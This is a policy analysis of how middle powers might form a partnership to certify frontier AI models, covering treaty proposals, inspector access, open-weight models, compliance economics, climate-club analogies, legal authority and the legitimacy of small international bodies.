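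That treaty would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. The population condition is harder to meet. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia easily meet the GDP condition, but together have only about 760 million people, less than a tenth of the world's total. They would need India or a long list of other populous countries to join. This would make the group harder to assemble, but critics could less easily dismiss it as a rich countries' club.

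The plan's penalties may be too severe for most governments to threaten credibly. Isolating the American economy would cost members far more than losing access to a model, and according to the summary, even this might not deter a superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach. The plan would also let members claim a right of self-defence in extreme cases, which would probably put off governments that only want tested products.

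### The American and Chinese version

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States. It would instead put the American and Chinese governments in charge, because most frontier AI development takes place in their countries. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

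| Proposal | Who starts | Main rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A group of willing states, ideally including the AI leaders | States must oversee frontier AI to a minimum standard | Loss of trade in AI products and inputs |
| *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* | Middle powers, once they reach the 20 per cent thresholds | Nobody may develop superintelligence | Trade restrictions, rising to economic isolation; self-defence in extreme cases |
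| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | No training above 10²⁴ operations, and monitoring from 10²² | Sanctions, then targeted cyber or military operations |

Under the MIRI draft, anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research on better algorithms. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the treaty would recognise a right to attack facilities developing superintelligence if other methods had failed.

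This design would get inspectors into the laboratories, but it gives middle powers little control, since a council of the United States and China would run the agreement and decide whether other states could join. Scher and colleagues also admit that the political will for it does not yet exist. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) thinks a pact between the two could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

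MIRI argues that a coalition can succeed even if some countries stay out, provided it controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing. Middle powers control important parts of the chip supply chain, but American companies dominate chip design and cloud computing.

### What the inspectors would need to see

It is feasible to audit states using public information. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) did this for 24 countries, using 22 indicators to assess how prepared they were for the risks of frontier AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked on the 2023 proposal, was one of the programme's leaders. Most of the countries had relatively well-prepared institutions, but fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting and sharing incidents. At least 17 of the 24 would therefore fail a certification that required such arrangements, although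 the assessment was not meant as a ranking. Public information could show whether a country had a reporting system, but auditors would have to visit to learn how well it worked.

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that limits on frontier development can be independently audited. Evaluators now get access to the models by agreement with the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask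 them to delay publication.

Even generous access may not give a foreign government enough to act on. When METR assessed how quickly Anthropic's research was accelerating, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers. METR had seen that evidence, but a government deciding on a certificate would have only the published version. Trager and colleagues suggest a partial remedy used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lets only a few staff see sensitive intelligence and binds them to secrecy.

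A partnership could refuse to certify any developer that kept its inspectors out, but the US government could also keep them out. Its June 2026 directive cut off access for foreign nationals, and a similar order could stop a Canadian inspector from examining a model. The partnership might do better to rely on American evaluators such as METR, provided it could help set the terms of their work.

An import rule also does not directly cover a model that a company uses only internally. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, points out that the most capable models are often unreleased, and urges Canada and the EU to jointly demand visibility into them. They could require a company to provide this information before it can sell its other models there.

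The members would have to agree on which models need a certificate, and thresholds based on training computation go out of date quickly. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in about 15 months. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the company's models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is South Korea's threshold. Some of them had advanced the frontier. A threshold based on what a model can do would last longer, but inspectors can test a model's abilities only once it exists.

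### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, no government can recall every copy or stop the file at its border. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best such model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

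The partnership might refuse to certify a closed model because it could help criminals attack power grids. If these gaps persist, a downloadable model with similar abilities could appear within three to seven months. The refusal would give members some time to repair their grids, but little lasting protection.

Members could still forbid hospitals, banks and cloud companies in their territory to run uncertified models. Most would obey, which would reduce the harm from unreliable AI, but criminals would not, so protection against them depends largely on what the developer does before releasing a model. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi's training. According to The Next Web, this lowered Kimi's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still well above the previous version's 33 per cent. A company that gives its model away also has less revenue at stake in any one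 market, although it may sell online access to the same model.

### Would a developer comply?

For a company that does depend on sales, the decision can be written as a simple inequality. It complies if

*p* × *s* × *R* > *C*

where *R* is its annual revenue, *s* the share that comes from the members' markets, *p* the probability that the members would really exclude it, and *C* the annual cost of compliance.

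Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at an annual rate. The other figures in this example are assumptions, including the regional shares. Suppose a rule that only requires reports would cost the company $0.3 billion a year. A mandatory test before release would have the same compliance cost, but it would also delay every release worldwide by a month, losing the company 4 per cent of its revenue. The total cost would be about $3 billion a year.

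| Members | Assumed share of revenue | Revenue at stake per year | Probability of exclusion needed for reports | Probability needed for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Norway, Singapore and Kenya | 4% | $2.7 billion | 11% | Over 100%, so the company refuses |
| The same four, Britain, Japan and South Korea | 15% | $10.2 billion | 3% | 30% |
| These seven and the EU | 35% | $23.8 billion | 1% | 13% |

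In this example, four small markets can obtain reports but cannot delay a release. The table probably overstates the partnership's leverage, because a company with fewer customers also spends less on computing. If those savings offset half of the lost revenue, all the required probabilities would double, and the seven countries would need a 60 per cent chance of exclusion to enforce the test.

That probability depends on how much the members would lose from exclusion. Suppose customers in the seven countries pay $10.2 billion a year for the models and get twice that much value from them, a net gain of $10.2 billion. If a certified rival offered 90 per cent of the value at the same price, exclusion would reduce that gain by about $2 billion a year. If no rival had a certificate, customers would lose the whole $10.2 billion. American retaliation would add to the losses in both cases.

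If the leading AI companies all refused certification together, the member countries would probably back down. They can therefore threaten one developer much more credibly than all of them. Their best first step might be to persuade a single frontier developer to accept certification, so that customers could switch to it if the others refused.

The members would also benefit from having their own model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries outside the two superpowers pool the first, most general stage of training and specialise in reliable AI for high-value industries. According to Brookings, five American technology companies expected to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, so the members are unlikely to match the most advanced models soon. But they need only a substitute good enough to make excluding those models bearable.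 Kimi, a Chinese model, might already be good enough, but it would be awkward to exclude an American model for lack of a certificate and then rely on an uncertified Chinese one.

### What climate clubs suggest

William Nordhaus (2015) studied a similar problem in *Climate Clubs*. Every country benefits when others cut emissions, so each is tempted to leave the cost to the rest. In Nordhaus's model, the members of a club adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Without the tariff, the only stable coalitions make minimal cuts. With a tariff of a few per cent, a large club is stable at a moderate carbon price such as $25 a tonne. At $100 a tonne, even a 10 per cent tariff does not get every country to join. As in the table above, a modest penalty can be enough only when the rule costs little to follow.

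An AI partnership would find its penalty harder to sustain than Nordhaus's tariff. A large economy can gain from a small tariff because foreign sellers bear part of the cost, whereas a ban on a useful model hurts the members immediately. Nordhaus also chose a tariff on all goods because a charge on their carbon content alone would put too little pressure on outsiders. A ban limited to AI would likewise put too little pressure on a government whose country earns most of its export income from other goods and services.

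Nordhaus assumed that countries would change trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation. Hagen and Schneider (2021), in *Trade Sanctions and the Stability of Climate Coalitions*, found that retaliation can undermine the penalties, especially when the coalition is small. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, concluded that a club could still reduce emissions substantially, but that its success depended heavily on which large economies founded it. Both results are reasons to doubt a partnership without the United States and China. Such a partnership would also have to keep its bans within WTO limits. Adding the EU would help more than adding several small members.

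### A wider body or an earlier start?

*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) responds to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for democracies to coordinate their AI rules and restrict adversaries' access to chips. Ryan argues that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition. The authority to certify the most dangerous systems, and to restrict them where necessary, should therefore lie with "a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any single coalition". Under Ryan's proposal, the UN would work alongside regional organisations and independent assessors, and the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central part in setting testing standards.

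Ryan's practical objection is that inspectors need to see inside the places where the risks arise. It applies even more strongly to a partnership of middle powers than to Amodei's coalition, which would at least include the United States.

A wider body has support. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety in September 2026 (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). The following month, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

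The usual reply is that a small group can start sooner. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) describes global coordination as close to impossible at present, because the United States and China put national advantage first. It advises governments and companies to prepare for an AI crisis and plan how they would use it to advance cooperation. In such a crisis, a partnership that already had reliable tests and trained inspectors could offer them to a wider body. Ryan's article treats coordination among democracies as a beginning, so Ryan might accept this.

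But large groups are not always slow. In 1944, at President Franklin Roosevelt's invitation, 52 governments negotiated the convention that created ICAO in little more than a month. Trager and colleagues hoped for similar speed, with governments agreeing on the structure of the AI organisation within six months of a global summit. Governments have since held several AI summits without creating it. Aviation had a leading power that wanted an agreement, while neither the United States nor China has proposed a body that could refuse a certificate to its own developers. Until one of them does, a partnership of middle powers can start early only on the smaller task of deciding which models its members will admit.

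## What authority a partnership needs and what makes it legitimate

Few groups have had all the authority a partnership needs to decide which medicines or AI models to admit. The table compares the main cases. It includes the dolphin-safe label, even though the label belongs to one country, because WTO judges examined closely how it treated outsiders.

| Case | Source of legal force | Inspector | Penalty | Treatment of outsiders | Relation to the global body | Main failure |
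|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Coal and Steel Community | Treaty | High Authority officials | Fines on companies | No share in the tariff cuts, but a yearly chance to question the six | GATT waiver | Governments refused production quotas in 1959 |
| PIC/S (drug inspectors) | National laws that name its guide | National inspectors | Loss of a factory's licence | Any competent regulator can apply | Shares work with the WHO | Members repeat one another's inspections |
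| EU written confirmation for drug ingredients | EU law | The exporting country's regulator | Import ban | Any exporting country can apply for exemption | Subject to WTO trade rules | Misses poisons in other ingredients |
| US dolphin-safe label | US law | Captains and observers | Loss of the label | Stricter checks where Mexico's fleet fished | WTO judges reviewed it | Unequal treatment until 2016 |
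| Kimberley Process | National and EU laws | The exporting government, with visits by other participants | Removal from legal trade | Trade ban | UN endorsement and WTO waiver | Any participant can block reform |
| Paris MoU (ship inspection) | National and EU laws | Port inspectors | Detention, then a ban from ports | Inspection of ships under every flag | Enforces IMO and ILO conventions | Substandard ships can avoid its ports |
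| FATF (money laundering) | National laws | Experts from other countries | Public listing, which makes banks cautious | Reviews and listing, with little say in the rules | UN and IMF endorsement | Harm to charities and poor customers |
| EU AI Act | EU law | The AI Office | Fines, or removal from the market | Same duties for foreign developers | No binding global rules to follow | Few governments have copied it |
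| Paris Declaration on AI | None | None | Bad publicity | Open to new signatories | Separate from the UN's AI bodies | No common safety standard |
| International AI Organization (proposal) | National laws | National regulators, whom it would audit | Ban on AI trade | Same ban for every uncertified state | Undecided | Nobody has created it |

Only the coal and steel treaty, and the EU that grew out of it, let a common body fine companies directly. Other partnerships rely mostly on national law to enforce their standards, and this has usually been enough. Most failures came from vetoes, gaps in coverage or harm to bystanders.

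### Six powers, and where each comes from

1. **A legal basis in each member (national law).** Each member needs a law that makes the standard a condition of sale and names an authority to enforce it. Until the last member has passed its law, companies can sell uncertified products there and perhaps re-export them to the others.

2. **Access for inspectors (national law at home, a treaty abroad).** A government can order companies on its territory to admit its own inspectors, and it can invite foreign ones. But it can also withdraw the invitation when an inspection becomes embarrassing. A treaty can turn the invitation into a right among the members. For a factory or AI laboratory outside the partnership, the company has to agree to the inspection and its government must not forbid it.

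3. **A penalty that members will use (national law, with a treaty if members must use it).** Port authorities detained ships 688 times in 2025. A detention costs the port little and ends when the owner repairs the ship. Kimberley participants, by contrast, would not suspend Zimbabwe. A partnership therefore needs some mild penalties, such as extra tests or a temporary ban on sales to public bodies, before it excludes a company altogether. National law can supply all of these. Only a treaty can oblige a reluctant member to apply them, or allow a common body to impose fines itself.

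4. **A way to update the rules (national law).** Australia took between 6 and 26 months to adopt new editions of the drug inspectors' guide. That may be tolerable for factories, but if AI algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a limit on training computation would be out of date by a factor of nearly 50 after 26 months. Parliaments could fix the aim of an AI rule in law and let a regulator change the threshold by an order that they can overturn.

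5. **A decision rule that avoids deadlock (a treaty).** An informal group can vote by majority, but the outvoted member has no duty to comply. If the members want majority votes to bind everyone, they have to agree to that in a treaty. They could still require unanimity to admit a country or extend the partnership to a new field, and use majority votes for technical updates. Some decisions need no vote at all. A published formula produces the lists of bad shipping flags, so no government has to vote against a friend.

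6. **An appeal (national courts for companies, a treaty for a common tribunal).** A company that loses its certificate can sue in the country that blocks its product. Courts in four countries might then reach four different conclusions about one factory. A common tribunal would avoid this, but its rulings bind the members only if a treaty says so. Companies from outside the partnership should be able to use it too, since they have no government at the table to speak for them.

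The treaty could therefore be short, covering only inspectors' rights, majority votes, the duty to apply penalties and the tribunal, and leaving the rest to national law. A group could also start without a treaty, as the drug inspectors did in 1995, and accept that it cannot overrule a member. Such a group would find it hard to sustain the "functional sovereignty" in the Takshashila brief.

Supporters of middle-power cooperation have not proposed giving a partnership this much authority. In May, Emerson (2026) noted in *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and why this has become a global necessity* that nobody had yet proposed a new institution to carry out Carney's idea, and suggested some kind of steering group. A steering group can coordinate governments, but it would have none of the six powers.

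### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

A partnership could hold all six powers and still have no right to use them on outsiders. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a way to judge whether international bodies, including networks of regulators, have the right to use their powers.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, separate two meanings of legitimacy. A body is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. When a body is legitimate in the normative sense, its officials are morally justified in making rules and penalizing disobedience. Other people have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even if they would have written a particular rule differently.

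Legitimacy is a lower standard than justice. Governments disagree about what justice between rich and poor countries requires, and making the world fairer takes working institutions, which could not exist if they had to be perfectly just first. If a legitimate body has flaws, its critics should try to reform it before they reject it.

Buchanan and Keohane propose a combination of criteria for legitimacy after rejecting three simpler tests. They do not require the consent of every state, because many governments do not represent their people and the requirement would give tyrannies a veto. They also find the consent of democracies insufficient. A small democracy may have no realistic choice but to join a body such as the WTO, so its consent is hardly voluntary, and officials make many decisions that voters never see. Finally, they argue that global democracy is not feasible, because there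 is no worldwide political community to hold the elections or debate the results.

- **Ongoing consent of democratic states.** Without the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights, there is a strong presumption that the body is illegitimate. A few of them may still refuse.
- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The body must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, freedom from forced labour and subsistence.
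- **Comparative benefit.** It must provide something that countries could not otherwise get. Its legitimacy comes into question if a feasible alternative would do significantly better without excessive costs of switching.
- **Institutional integrity.** Its conduct must not depart grossly from its own procedures and goals. One of their examples is the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s, which relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons.
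- **Accountability.** Somebody must be able to judge the body against a standard, get the information to do so, and make it pay for failure. Outsiders must also be able to contest who that somebody is and which standard applies.

The last requirement is needed because a body can be accountable to the wrong people. The World Bank, they note, has traditionally answered closely to its biggest donors, but this did not ensure that it considered the people its rules affected. They also presume that a body is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need to assess it, much as a buyer distrusts a seller who will not let a mechanic look at the car.

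A body has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of the criteria it meets, but a very valuable body with no realistic alternative may be legitimate despite a serious defect.

Small groups often put pressure on countries that never joined, which raises a further problem. In *Protecting Future Generations Through Minilateralism*, Huseby, Hovi and Skodvin (2024) adapted the criteria to climate clubs that any country may join if it accepts the obligations. They think the main difficulty is the penalties on countries that stay out, so they add a test of proportionality. They also drop the requirement of democratic consent. They argue that if Russia, China and Iran agreed to disarm and put mild sanctions on other nuclear powers that refused to disarm, it would be odd to call the arrangement illegitimate because its members were not democracies.

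### Applied to the drug inspectors

PIC/S does well on consent. Australia's parliament can reject each new edition of the guide, and any member can leave. India is a democracy and has not consented, but the criterion allows for a few such exceptions. Nothing in a guide to clean factories violates human rights, although a standard that closed small manufacturers and left poor patients without medicine would come closer.

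PIC/S provides a real benefit, but a smaller one than it aimed for, because members still repeat many of one another's inspections. This shortfall also counts against the network's integrity, but only slightly, since it has openly asked its members for the reasons. If countries came to rely on the WHO's list of trusted regulators instead, and the list saved more inspections than PIC/S does, the WHO, which is the more open body, would gain the advantage in comparative benefit.

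PIC/S is weakest on accountability, because exporters in countries such as India have to follow its guide but have little say in it. Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting the "notice and comment" procedure of national administrative law, in which officials publish a draft and anyone may respond. PIC/S could easily do this by letting any manufacturer or patients' group comment on every draft and publishing its answers to the main objections. Despite this weakness, PIC/S is legitimate on these criteria.

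### Applied to the AI organisation

The 2023 plan for an International AI Organization is only a design, so it can't yet be tested against some criteria. One of these is democratic consent, which would depend on who joined. The American government's refusal to join would not by itself make the organisation illegitimate, provided most other democracies took part. With only four or five members, the organisation would have much less legitimacy in imposing a ban that affected everyone else.

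The proposed penalty is harder to defend, because the import ban would also cover goods made using an uncertified state's AI. Workers who make those goods would be penalized for a decision by a developer or regulator in another country. A ban that broad would probably fail the test of proportionality. A ban on only the uncertified model would be much more likely to pass.

Comparative benefit is uncertain. No existing body certifies AI regulators, so the organisation would not have to outperform an existing one, but it would still have to make people safer. If the most dangerous systems came from states outside it, or from models anyone could download, members would have imposed heavy burdens on outsiders for little protection.

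There are good reasons to leave much of the evidence with national regulators, as the plan does, but this secrecy conflicts with the demand for information. The organisation could publish its criteria, its decisions and the reasons for them, and let a few cleared experts from non-member countries examine the rest. The suggested board seats for the states with the most advanced AI raise the IMF's problem again, because the organisation would have the strongest incentive to relax its rules for the countries whose developers matter most.

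### Should everyone who is affected have a voice?

The strongest objection to a small group is that it decides how much risk is acceptable for people who have no say in it. Suppose nine governments approve a powerful AI model after concluding that it has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a global disaster. Even if their experts measured the risk correctly, people in Bangladesh bear it too, and no expert can determine how much danger they ought to accept for benefits that may go mostly to others. On this view, only a body in which everyone has a voice may make that choice.

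Robyn Eckersley, whom Huseby and colleagues quote, made a similar charge against exclusive climate groups, calling them "elitist, procedurally unjust, self-serving". Some of Buchanan and Keohane's own points support the objection. Democratic governments answer to their own voters and tend to be richer than others, so a body accountable only to them may work against the world's poorest people. Powerful states are also generally less of a threat to weak ones when they act inside a shared institution, where weak states are the majority, than when they act outside it.

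Defenders of small groups reply that universal bodies often can't act. UN climate negotiations work by consensus, so any country can block a decision. A few WTO members twice stopped an e-commerce agreement from being added to the organization's rules. Countries that take part in negotiations may also have little influence. Buchanan and Keohane cite Richard Steinberg's finding that poor countries' consent in the trade negotiations of 1986 to 1994 was merely nominal because the alternatives were so unattractive.

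Philosophers also dispute whether being affected by a decision entitles someone to a vote on it. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* argues that it does not, because countries do not yet depend on one another enough. That argument is reasonable for tuna labels but less convincing for AI, where one developer's mistake could affect every country with an internet connection.

Universal bodies do have the defects described in the reply about vetoes, but that does not show that small groups treat outsiders better. When WTO members fail to agree, the old rules stay in place, whereas a partnership's import ban changes what outsiders can sell. The objection is also stronger against some decisions than others. If nine governments demand extra tests, other countries lose some trade but are no less safe, while if the nine approve a dangerous model on the world's behalf, nobody outside can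 undo the harm. A small group therefore has a better claim to require caution in its own market than to declare a global risk acceptable.

Membership matters as well. Emerson's likely core group is the EU and its larger members, Norway, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, nearly all rich. He wants to bring in India and Brazil, partly to avoid the "West" label, but notes that the BRICS countries, a group that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China, struggle to develop common positions because they are so diverse. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, see the same trade-off in AI, and expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies and less common ground in broader groups. They still want poorer countries to have more access to the bodies that write AI standards, because the standards would otherwise lack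 legitimacy and might not suit those countries' needs.

### What the public accepts

Whether people believe a small group is entitled to act is a separate question, and researchers have studied it mostly for climate agreements. They typically use conjoint experiments, which show people pairs of imaginary agreements with randomly varied features and ask which they prefer. From thousands of these choices, they can estimate how much each feature affects people's preferences.

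*Minilateralism or the UNFCCC?* (Gampfer 2016) reports the most direct test, using conjoint experiments with nationally representative samples in the United States and India. Small-group agreements tended to receive low support, but support rose with certain designs, above all those that combined members-only benefits with sanctions against non-members. The sanctions that raised public support also make such agreements hardest to justify to anyone concerned with fairness to outsiders.

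In *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, Bechtel and Scheve (2012) varied the number of countries in a climate agreement. They surveyed 2,000 people each in France, Germany and Britain and 2,500 in the United States, and each person made four choices. An agreement among 80 countries was about 20 per cent more likely to win support than one among 20, and with 160 countries support rose by a further 10 per cent. Raising household costs by half a per cent of GDP reduced support by about 20 per cent, so expanding an agreement from 20 to 80 countries roughly offset the effect of that extra cost. Independent monitoring and low sanctions for missed targets also increased support.

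The number of member countries seems to matter because people think a larger agreement will work better and share the burden more fairly. It affected support more among people who cared about cutting emissions and among those who had matched other players' contributions in a game. People with these motives may accept a small group if it can show results.

A later experiment supports this in part. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain about a carbon tax. Approval was 53 per cent if their country acted alone and 59 per cent if other major economies did the same. When people were told that the tax would prevent only a few of the damaging effects of climate change, other countries' participation made almost no difference to approval. The experiment compared acting alone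 with acting together, so it cannot show whether people would approve of action by a dozen countries as much as action by 190.

The evidence on AI has the same limit. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose proposals that put safety ahead of innovation 12 percentage points more often than the reverse, and chose international over national regulation by about 3 points. The preference for international rules appeared in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents favoured national rules. This is mildly good news for a middle-power partnership, since the public in likely member countries wants international rules and mostly cares more about safety than about who writes them.

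Climate results may also exaggerate the problem for a drug partnership. Each country that cuts emissions makes the policy work better for everyone, whereas a certificate protects Norwegian patients even if only a few countries require it. AI is closer to the climate case, because a dangerous system in a country that never joined can still harm the members.

People who take part in negotiations also seem attached to universal bodies. A survey by Mattias Hjerpe and Naghmeh Nasiritousi, with nearly a thousand responses from government and non-government participants in UN climate conferences, found no obvious alternative to the UN negotiations, according to Linköping University. But the respondents had chosen to attend, so they may have been more loyal to the process than their colleagues at home.

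### Four relations to a global body

A partnership can borrow some of its legitimacy from a more open body. How much it can borrow depends on what it asks for.

A partnership can enforce a global body's rules, as European port inspectors do with the shipping conventions. A partnership that does this needs the least justification, but frontier AI has no binding global standard to enforce.

**A global body can endorse rules the partnership has written.** The UN Security Council endorsed the diamond scheme and the money-laundering standards. An endorsement adds no legal duty unless its text creates one, and it usually comes after the small group has shown that its rules work. The global body can also invite countries to form such groups in advance. SWP, a research institute in Berlin, cites Article 6 of the Paris Agreement on climate change, which allows smaller groups of countries to trade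 emission credits.

**A partnership can obtain a waiver from trade rules.** The coal and steel countries and the diamond traders both did this. A waiver protects the partnership legally, but it doesn't mean the other members of the trade agreement approve, and they can attach conditions to it. A partnership that treats all suppliers alike may not need one.

**The partnership can compete with the global body** by writing rules in a field that body already covers, which the partnership's members follow instead. The Takshashila brief's idea of "functional sovereignty" suggests this approach. Competing leaves members free to act, but it gives outsiders the most reason to object.

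These relations can change over time or overlap, as they did for diamonds. For an AI partnership, the most realistic aim is an endorsement, perhaps from the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Until it was endorsed, the partnership would have to justify its legitimacy by its results and by how fairly it treated applicants.

### What competition costs

Competing standards place the heaviest burden on those with the fewest resources. In the amoxicillin example, if a rival group required its own inspection at the same price, the small factory's inspection cost would double to 2.4 cents per capsule, while the large factory's would still be only about 0.024 cents. The small factory might give up one or both markets. A ministry with three trade officials has a similar problem, because it cannot follow drafts in Geneva, Paris and New Delhi at once.

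Rival rules may also differ, as the EU and South Korean thresholds for AI models do. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) describes a partial remedy called functional equivalence, in which countries keep different rules but aim for the same level of security and accountability. If regulators accepted each other's tests on that basis, companies would not have to repeat them. Somebody would still have to decide which rules were equivalent, and a country outside both groups would have no part in that decision.

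Global bodies can also lose money and staff. Emerson reports that the American withdrawal from the WHO left its budget $1.28 billion short. A drug partnership would ask many of the governments that support the WHO for funds and experts, and any inspectors it borrowed would be unavailable to the WHO.

The argument for competition is that a slow institution improves when its members can go elsewhere. Falkner (2015) thought climate clubs could help "re-legitimate" the global climate regime when shifts in power had slowed negotiations. Kerry and colleagues expect overlapping AI bodies to act as natural experiments, in which some approaches fail and others do better than expected.

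The cases so far show little sign of this effect. The G7 restricted Russian diamonds outside the Kimberley Process, whose participants still could not agree on a new definition of conflict diamonds in 2025 or 2026. A substitute for the WTO's appeal court has operated since 2020, and the original still has no judges. Reform is hard in both organisations because a single government can block it, and a rival body does not remove that veto. Competition might work better on an institution that decides by majority.

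Global bodies have been more willing to use a small group's work, as the IMF did with the money-laundering standards and the WHO did when it cooperated with PIC/S on sterile medicines. A partnership that wanted a global body to adopt its work could plan for this from the start. The e-commerce agreement is a precedent, because its separate dispute procedure lapses if the WTO's full membership adopts the agreement. An AI or drug partnership could promise to replace its standard with a global one that protected people at least as well. Its members would be tempted to find every global standard too weak, so the tribunal that hears outsiders' appeals should decide whether one is strong enough.
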